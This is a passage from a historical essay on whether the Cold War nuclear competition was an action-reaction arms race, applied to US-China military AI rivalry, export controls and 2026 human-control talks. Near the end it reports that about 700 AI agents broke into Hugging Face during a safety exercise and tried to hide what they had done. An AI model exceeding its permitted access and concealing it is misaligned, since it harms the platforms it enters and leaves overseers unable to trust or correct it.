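| On submarines | 1972–87 | Action and reaction |
| All strategic warheads | 1967–84 | No interaction |

This is a reasonable way to look for competition, since a missile designer studies the rival's missiles rather than its whole budget. But the submarine result covers the years after the 1972 agreement, which limited both countries' launchers and gave both a reason to put more warheads on each missile. Their figures could therefore look like responses to each other even if both countries were responding to the treaty. Smith also warns that a researcher with so many choices of data, period and method can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

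Another problem with spending totals is that they measure what a country spends rather than the military capability it gains. A more accurate warhead can be as effective as a much larger one, and a country can improve accuracy with better gyroscopes and a new guidance computer while its total budget stays flat or falls. The rival's planners will notice the improvement even though it doesn't appear in the budget figures. Warhead counts don't capture it either, because a warhead that lands within 200 metres of its target counts the same as one that misses by 700.

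### Wohlstetter's challenge

Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1958 that a large arsenal might not deter, argued in 1974 that there was no arms race to explain. The first of his two articles in *Foreign Policy*, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), dealt with the belief that American officials always overestimated the Soviet Union and then built too much. He collected 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretaries of Defense's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and compared them with what the Soviets deployed. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two cases. In 42 cases the Soviets deployed more than the top of the range. The actual increase in ICBMs was on average three times the mid-range prediction.

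Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), covers the American side. In 1974 dollars, the American strategic budget was over $19 billion in each of its three peak years between 1956 and 1961, then fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1961 to reach $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons also fell, from a peak two and a half times the 1972 figure. The number of offensive warheads had risen by about half since 1958–60, but their average yield had fallen to less than a quarter of its earlier level. Over the same years Soviet spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy. Wohlstetter thought it made no sense to talk of a race between two countries moving in different directions.

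Wohlstetter also attacked the logic of the spiral. A government that expects a bigger threat may decide that no response is worth the money, as Robert McNamara did when he rejected a heavy missile defence of American cities. Underestimating a threat can also lead to spending. According to Wohlstetter, the studies behind the huge American air defences of the early 1950s assumed that the country would not have to deal with ICBMs until the late 1960s. Planners might have spent less on SAGE if they had expected the missiles sooner.

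An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had very rarely turned out to be greater than the official worst case. Wohlstetter has the better evidence on the number of launchers between 1962 and 1972, because he used counts. But his series begins just after the missile gap, the best-known American overestimate, and ends before the arguments about accuracy. He pointed out that during the missile gap, Americans had also underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. American intelligence later overestimated both the accuracy and the number of Soviet warheads. American officials thus underestimated some Soviet programmes and overestimated others.

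The two budgets could have moved in opposite directions even if each country was reacting to the other. In Richardson's equations, a country reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal, not to its growth. If A starts at 20 and B at 2 in the stable race above, A's arms at first fall by 28 a year while B's rise by 26. The mid-1960s looked something like this. The United States had finished most of its Minuteman build-up, while the Soviets had only about 200 ICBMs in 1964–65 and then expanded their force from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. They may have been catching up with an American force that had stopped growing. But a government that spent a fixed share of a growing economy on weapons would have produced much the same budget figures.

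Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in *Foreign Policy* in 1975. According to his grandson (Warnke 2019, *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*), he accepted Wohlstetter's scholarship but thought that competing for nuclear advantage was senseless. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other. His examples were missile defence and MIRV, although the motive for MIRV is disputed. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and take further steps if Moscow responded.

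Wohlstetter's figures seem to show that the Soviets had not responded to American restraint, since American spending fell for 13 years and Soviet spending did not. But during those years the United States put MIRVs on its missiles, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads rather than dollars would not have noticed any restraint.

### Reactions that do not look like reactions

Warnke's apes copy each other, but a government can respond to its rival in ways that a statistical test would miss. A new missile takes years to develop, so planners have to respond to what they expect the rival to have when the missile is ready. If Americans in 1965 built something to defeat a Soviet defence they expected in 1970, the response would appear in the data five years before its cause. If the Soviets then cancelled the defence, the data would show a response without a cause.

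A government can also respond with a different kind of weapon. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives an example from the start of the Cold War. By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces by about 85 per cent, and the Soviet Union had not done the same. Instead of matching the larger Soviet army, the Americans relied on nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. A comparison of troop numbers alone would miss this response.

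Wohlstetter argued against the idea of an arms spiral, but he gives another example of action and reaction. The United States moved from heavy bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles with smaller warheads largely because Soviet air defences had improved, and this reduced the explosive power of the American arsenal. He also cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1958 that new technology could make arms races less dangerous. A government that can improve its weapons can shift money to better ones instead of adding more, and a treaty that forbids improvements may push it to build more weapons.

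This defence of action and reaction explains too much if building more, building less and building something else all count as reactions, because nothing a government does could then be evidence against the idea. Wohlstetter called this version a "portentous tautology". To avoid that, a historian has to say which programme responded to which, and what evidence would show otherwise. The Soviet mobile missiles pass this test fairly well, because Soviet specialists warned their leaders about American warheads before the government changed its plans. The American missile defence of 1967 does not, because the announced reason was China.

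### Where new weapons began

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1989) that the United States usually introduced a new military technology first and the Soviet Union typically responded. He compared how the two countries developed new weapons, using designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences.

He also found that the two countries developed new weapons differently. In the United States a new weapon usually began with scientists who had an idea and built support among colleagues and officers. They promoted it more widely until an outside event gave them an opening, and then senior officials endorsed it. Soviet leaders more often directed innovation from the top, and they could order work on something the Americans had already shown to be possible. On this account, the foreign threat entered the American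 process late, as a reason to fund an existing idea, and the Soviet process early.

SAGE fits the American pattern closely. Its computer came from a university project that needed a new sponsor, and the Soviet atomic test led to the funding. The missile shield that President Reagan announced in 1983 also fits. In *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, Evangelista (1989) writes that the initiative came mainly from physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories such as Livermore. By March 1982, a year before Reagan's announcement, an investment advisory firm was telling arms-industry investors that funding for missile defence had risen 57 per cent in a year and would double in the next.

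The Soviet cases are more mixed. The decision to copy IBM came from the top and followed an American lead. But Soviet marshals asked for missile defence before the United States had any ICBMs, and Soviet engineers were the first to destroy a missile's warhead in a test. Mikhail Lavrentyev, a scientist, also started a campaign for computers, though he used the American example to persuade the leadership. Evangelista's detailed case studies were about tactical nuclear weapons, which may be why computing does not always fit his account.

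If he is broadly right, the Soviets reacted to the Americans much more than the Americans reacted to them. In Richardson's equations, k is then close to zero, so kl is too, and the race can't escalate without limit however strongly B reacts. If k is zero and the other numbers match the stable example, A settles at 5 and B at 7.5. If A's own laboratories and politics then raise g from 10 to 20, A settles at 10 and B follows to 10. Both arsenals grow although A never responds to B. American restraint would have slowed the Soviets, as Warnke hoped, but Soviet restraint would have done little to slow the Americans.

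### Services, laboratories and contractors

Some writers go further and attribute both countries' arms to domestic causes. Smith quotes the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought action and reaction "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" because governments followed their own armaments policies. In 1974 Congressman Les Aspin said on television that the Pentagon was never competing with the Soviet Union, and that the real competition was between the Army and the Navy.

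Domestic interests help explain many cases in computing. The Air Force wanted SAGE partly to outdo the Army's missiles, and engineers offered more accurate guidance before anyone had a plan that needed it. The Soviet government bought three new ICBMs when one might have been enough, largely to satisfy rival design bureaus. The Soviet air-defence journals that Lepingwell read never mentioned the decline of American air defence, an omission that suited a service seeking money. Contractors had financial reasons to encourage new weapons, but it is hard to show that they started any of these programmes. They mattered more in sustaining programmes and shaping them.

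Wohlstetter objected to the domestic explanation, arguing that rivalry between the services does not have to raise spending because other parts of the government compete for the same money and some officials exist to cut budgets. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had cancelled many projects after spending heavily on them, including the B-70 bomber and a nuclear-powered aircraft it had worked on for ten years. He thought outside influences affected both the rivalry between the services and the rivalry with Moscow. He attributed the rise in American spending after the Korean War and its fall in the 1960s largely to political events and a better understanding of what nuclear weapons could do.

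Domestic explanations account well for which weapon a country built but poorly for when it funded the weapon. The US Air Force failed to get a proper radar network in 1948 but got one after the Soviet atomic test, with the same laboratories. The rival's actions mattered most to the timing of funding, even when they had no influence on the design.

### Locks and satellites

Some advances in electronics gave the other side no reason to build more. The United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks (permissive action links), which prevent anyone from arming a weapon until a distant command centre sends the code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Wohlstetter used them as an example of a technical change that could help both sides, since neither government wanted an unauthorised act to start a war. He also argued that the risk of an accidental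 explosion depends on safety devices and on how tightly leaders control the weapons, not only on the number of warheads.

The locks could stop a rogue officer but not a president misled by a false warning. They also made a country more dependent on its command centres, since a locked weapon is useless if an attack kills everyone who can send the code. Both countries' command rockets were meant to guard against that danger.

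Satellites did more to limit the competition as a whole. A treaty is worth little if neither side can check whether the other is keeping it, and in 1972 the Soviet government would not accept foreign inspectors at its missile bases. Wohlstetter wrote that the arms agreements of that year would have been impossible without precise remote surveillance. Satellite photographs could show silos, submarines under construction and large radars. They could not show warheads, so the United States relied on other sensors that followed Soviet flight tests. The 1979 agreement counted every missile of a type as if it carried the largest number of warheads ever tested on it, so each side could check the number of warheads.

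Deeper cuts would have needed better inspection, because fifty hidden missiles would add 5 per cent to a force of 1,000 but 50 per cent to a force of 100. Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser who had dismissed the cybernetics gap, once suggested that inspection might have to double if forces were halved.

The gains from the locks did not depend on the technology that alarmed the other side. A lock works on a crude bomb as well as on an accurate missile, and the early ones were simple devices that hardly counted as computers. The United States could have had all the benefit without improving its guidance.

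Action and reaction mostly explain the record on satellites. A photograph used to count a country's silos can also be used to target them. In 1961 satellite photographs helped end the American belief in a missile gap, but later ones started the argument over the Soviet Tallinn system and fed Soviet fears of an American first strike.

But satellite photographs alone put silos in little danger, because a missile that usually misses by a kilometre is little threat to a silo even if the attacker knows exactly where it is. The alarm came from combining good maps with accurate guidance and several warheads on each missile, whereas treaty verification needed only the maps. The two governments could in principle have kept the satellites and limited missile accuracy, but the photographs could not show how accurate a missile in its silo was.

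## What the Cold War record implies for military AI

The present competition between the United States and China over military AI differs from the nuclear rivalry in several ways. For example, satellites could count missile silos, but no sensor can show what a rival's software can do. Writers on AI still look to the Cold War for guidance, but they draw very different advice from it.

### Different lessons from the same history

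In the mid-2010s campaigners wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, before an AI arms race could begin. The historian Edward Geist replied in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016) that one was already well under way, because AI research had long been connected with defence. He thought the realistic aim was to manage it. He wanted AI researchers to develop a security culture, keep track of what governments were building, and hold informal talks with colleagues abroad (Track II diplomacy) that might help prepare for arms control.

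The Cold War record supports Geist's premise that the Pentagon paid for much of American AI, from the programming language LISP to Strategic Computing, better than his conclusion that this was an arms race. A government can pay for research without racing anyone. President Kennedy's panel saw little to fear in Soviet cybernetics, and Congress in 1983 worried more about Japan than about the Soviet Union. The record gives stronger support to Geist's warning that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not choose or attack targets. For example, neither the displays that sent American bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 nor the KGB's computer model of American strength could fire a weapon.

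Leese, a US Navy captain, considers how the United States can win its competition with China. He recommends that it compete where its technology is strongest, demonstrate its new weapons openly as President Reagan did, and combine these demonstrations with diplomacy. He expects embargoes to have only a limited effect unless defence companies and universities also protect their work better. He accepts that some cooperation with China must continue, since it helps to avoid war and gives the rest of the strategy time to work.

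The open display of Assault Breaker and the missile shield impressed Soviet officers, but it also gave the Soviet arms industry an argument for programmes of its own. Most of these were never built because the country was short of money. Leese himself points out that China has learned from Soviet mistakes and runs a more resilient economy. A similar display may therefore persuade a richer government to spend more instead of discouraging it.

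The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), warns of two barely controlled races, one among a handful of AI companies and one between the United States and China, and compares them with the years that led to the Cuban missile crisis. He also compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and combine security flaws in widely used software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months.

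Ferguson thinks the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, could reasonably fear an American cyberattack during that interval and might act first. China could, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, as a step towards controlling the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. To prevent this, Ferguson wants an arms control agreement that covers AI and a joint American and Chinese effort to stop models like Mythos from spreading.

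Part of his case depends on China wanting to talk. He notes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but argues that China should want limits now because it is behind and exposed. The Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, yet it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and built its own bomb. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* notes that Robert McNamara's case for restraint needed an opponent who also thought further competition was futile. According to the historian Hal Brands, the Soviet leaders who followed Khrushchev did not think so.

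Neither superpower attacked the other during the Cold War to prevent a technical lead, even though Americans expected a dangerous window in the early 1980s and Soviet planners feared accurate American warheads. Fear of nuclear retaliation held both back, but that fear might not deter a government from inspecting cargo ships. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* also uses the late 1950s as its precedent, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The best-known of those fears, that there was a missile gap, turned out to be false.

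In July, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) gave nearly the opposite advice to Ferguson's. It argued that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States complies, as the institute says the Soviets did with nuclear agreements. The Soviets did cheat in at least one important case. In 1989 their government admitted that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. American satellites had found it years earlier, during construction. A government running a forbidden AI model in an ordinary data centre would be much harder to catch, so cheating is a more serious worry for AI than it was for radars.

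### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

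Military AI spending is nowhere near this level. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent. He also said the competition is over adoption, and he expects the advantage to go to the military that works out how to use AI best, which may not be the one that gets it first.

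Scharre's figures on spending are persuasive, but the test suits computing poorly. If a government spends 1 per cent of its defence budget on AI and doubles that spending in a year, the whole budget grows by only 1 per cent. Even the nuclear rivalry, which he gives as a classic arms race, fails the test for long periods, since American strategic spending was falling while the United States developed MIRV. Computers were also a small part of the cost of most strategic systems, including SAGE.

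Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. The harm comes from how those other states respond. Scharre worries most about a competition in speed. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, once asked what the United States would do if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people can, "even if they're bad". In financial markets, trading programs that react within milliseconds have caused sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war that way.

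The Cold War supports this fear quite well. When missiles cut the time for a decision, both countries automated their warning systems and prepared to launch quickly. But both also spent heavily on ways to avoid deciding fast, including submarines, mobile missiles and Perimeter, which suggests that Scharre's trap can be escaped.

He also fears that governments will skip tests in order to field AI first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the skipped tests on a funding deadline, so the example shows that militaries cut corners, but not that foreign competition causes it.

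### Where official texts name the rival

American officials often name China as the rival. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the commission asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip technology, and that many of its members came from the industry. Chip controls followed in 2022, but the rise in spending did not, if Scharre's rough figures are right.

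In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. This is as clear a statement of action and reaction as any from the Cold War, but Hicks was responding to Chinese ships and missiles rather than to Chinese AI. NATO had wanted Assault Breaker for the same reason, to counter an opponent's greater numbers. In both cases the United States turned to advanced computing in response to an existing military competition.

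In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first warfighting force". Ferguson describes a programme that includes swarms, AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and simulations to keep ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", who are not identified. In an order quoted by Lawfare, Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what its users want. This is better evidence for Scharre's second fear than the Osprey is, because an official in charge of weapons accepts a safety risk and gives competition as the reason.

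In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary government reviews of powerful AI models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. Ferguson cites a report that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, had opposed the original. A political action committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a founder of OpenAI has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Its backers would benefit from lighter rules whatever China did. The American armed services took equally convenient views of the Tallinn system, but with AI, officials and companies are using competition with China as an argument against restrictions.

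The Chinese evidence is less direct. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in 2017 that its early thinking about AI drew on close study of American programmes, especially the Third Offset, a 2014 plan to regain a technological lead. The first two offsets had relied on nuclear weapons and then on precision weapons. Chinese officers also followed Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, much as Soviet officers had followed American precision weapons in the 1980s. But Kania also found that Chinese strategists were struck when AlphaGo, a program that a Google-owned London company had built with no military purpose, beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

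China's defence white paper of July 2019 warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in technology, and admitted that the Chinese military lagged far behind the world's leading forces. The paper shows that the Chinese government perceived a gap. The passage does not name the United States, although another part of the paper accuses the United States of intensifying competition among major countries.

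More recently, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that the country should study and prevent the risks of frontier technologies and give special protection to strategic assets. Ferguson treats this as a rational fear of the American lead, but the words he quotes mention no country and could also reflect worry about AI at home. He also thinks that press reports exaggerated AI's part in the American strikes on Iran in 2026 but still almost certainly frightened America's adversaries. Such fear is plausible, given how seriously Soviet planners took Assault Breaker, but he cites no Chinese document as evidence of it.

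### Companies, copies and chips

The American government supplied most of the money for computing in the 1950s, but private companies now supply most of the money for AI. Ferguson assumes that four of them will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the lower figure is $800 billion a year, more than the American defence budget on which Scharre based his 0.7 per cent.

CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, stresses that these companies pursue profit and that the leading ones do not build weapons. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge thinks the supposed contest between states is a struggle for market share between a few large firms. In Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, spending driven by that struggle would count as grievance, not as reaction. If this view is right, AI would advance quickly without any military demand, and the armed forces would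 mostly be customers. The Pentagon's Maven system, for instance, now runs on Palantir software and uses Anthropic's Claude model.

Military demand is growing all the same. Chatham House (2026), a London institute, reports that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide, and that smaller countries may use it to catch up. Even with two main players in the Cold War, it was often hard to tell who was reacting to whom, and more buyers will make it harder.

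Software also spreads faster than hardware did. Soviet missiles got digital guidance about 12 years after American ones, but if Anthropic is right, a lead like the one Mythos gave lasts 18 months at most. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. Unlike the Soviet copying of IBM's machines, distillation needs neither blueprints nor a new factory. A short lead gives the other side less to fear in the long run, but it may also tempt the leader to use the advantage before it disappears, which is the danger Ferguson has in mind.

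A lead in AI is much harder to measure than a lead in aircraft or tanks. Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that a government can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks and decide not to fight, but cannot easily tell whose drone-swarm software is better without fighting. CEPA complains that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story. The CIA had the same trouble with Soviet AI in 1964. Such uncertainty encourages planners to assume the worst. But Scharre also expects AI to make some things easier to see. American intelligence watched Russia prepare to invade Ukraine in 2022, and armies that cannot gather unseen have less chance of a surprise attack.

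Chips are the part of the competition that governments can most easily control. CoCom restricted exports of complete computers according to their speed. The United States now restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, and China cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Restricting the equipment is close to what J. Fred Bucy's panel recommended in 1976. Anthropic has predicted that with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in these controls.

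The export limits change with politics, as they did during détente. Trump has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, powerful but not the newest, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips.

Today's chip export controls could affect weapons more than the Cold War embargo did, because Soviet designers needed only a small number of computers for a missile-defence system, while training and running leading AI models takes enormous numbers of chips. The controls also have a side effect that CoCom's did not, since the more China's AI depends on chips that China cannot buy or make, the more China stands to gain from controlling Taiwan's factories.

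### Human control and the new dialogue

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it left both countries free to use AI in attack warning. Human control of the weapons did not prevent the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because computer errors affected what the people in control thought was happening.

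Scharre doubts that AI could be trusted to warn of a nuclear attack. Such a system learns from examples, and there are none of a surprise nuclear attack. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but nobody can check a program's estimate that there is a 70 per cent chance of attack. Scharre compares such a program with the KGB's model, which relied on worthless reports from abroad.

AI returned to the agenda in September 2026. Chinese and US delegations discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and a few days later Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI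 tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

Such a channel would be useful for incidents like a recent one in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that each government would want to know if an agent from the other country gained access to its networks without permission. He adds that both would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former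 National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not prevent an angry exchange after the false alarm of November 1979, but each government had a way to tell the other what it thought had gone wrong.

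On 11 November 2026 Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had established the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that, before leaving for China, he said the two sides would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed the dialogue's subject. Neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange due by November as its own meeting.

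Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described covers more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but its wording is looser. Bessent did not say what counts as major, and a person can be involved in a decision without having the time or information to change it. Perimeter would have met his description because it had a duty crew, even though that crew was cut off in a bunker.
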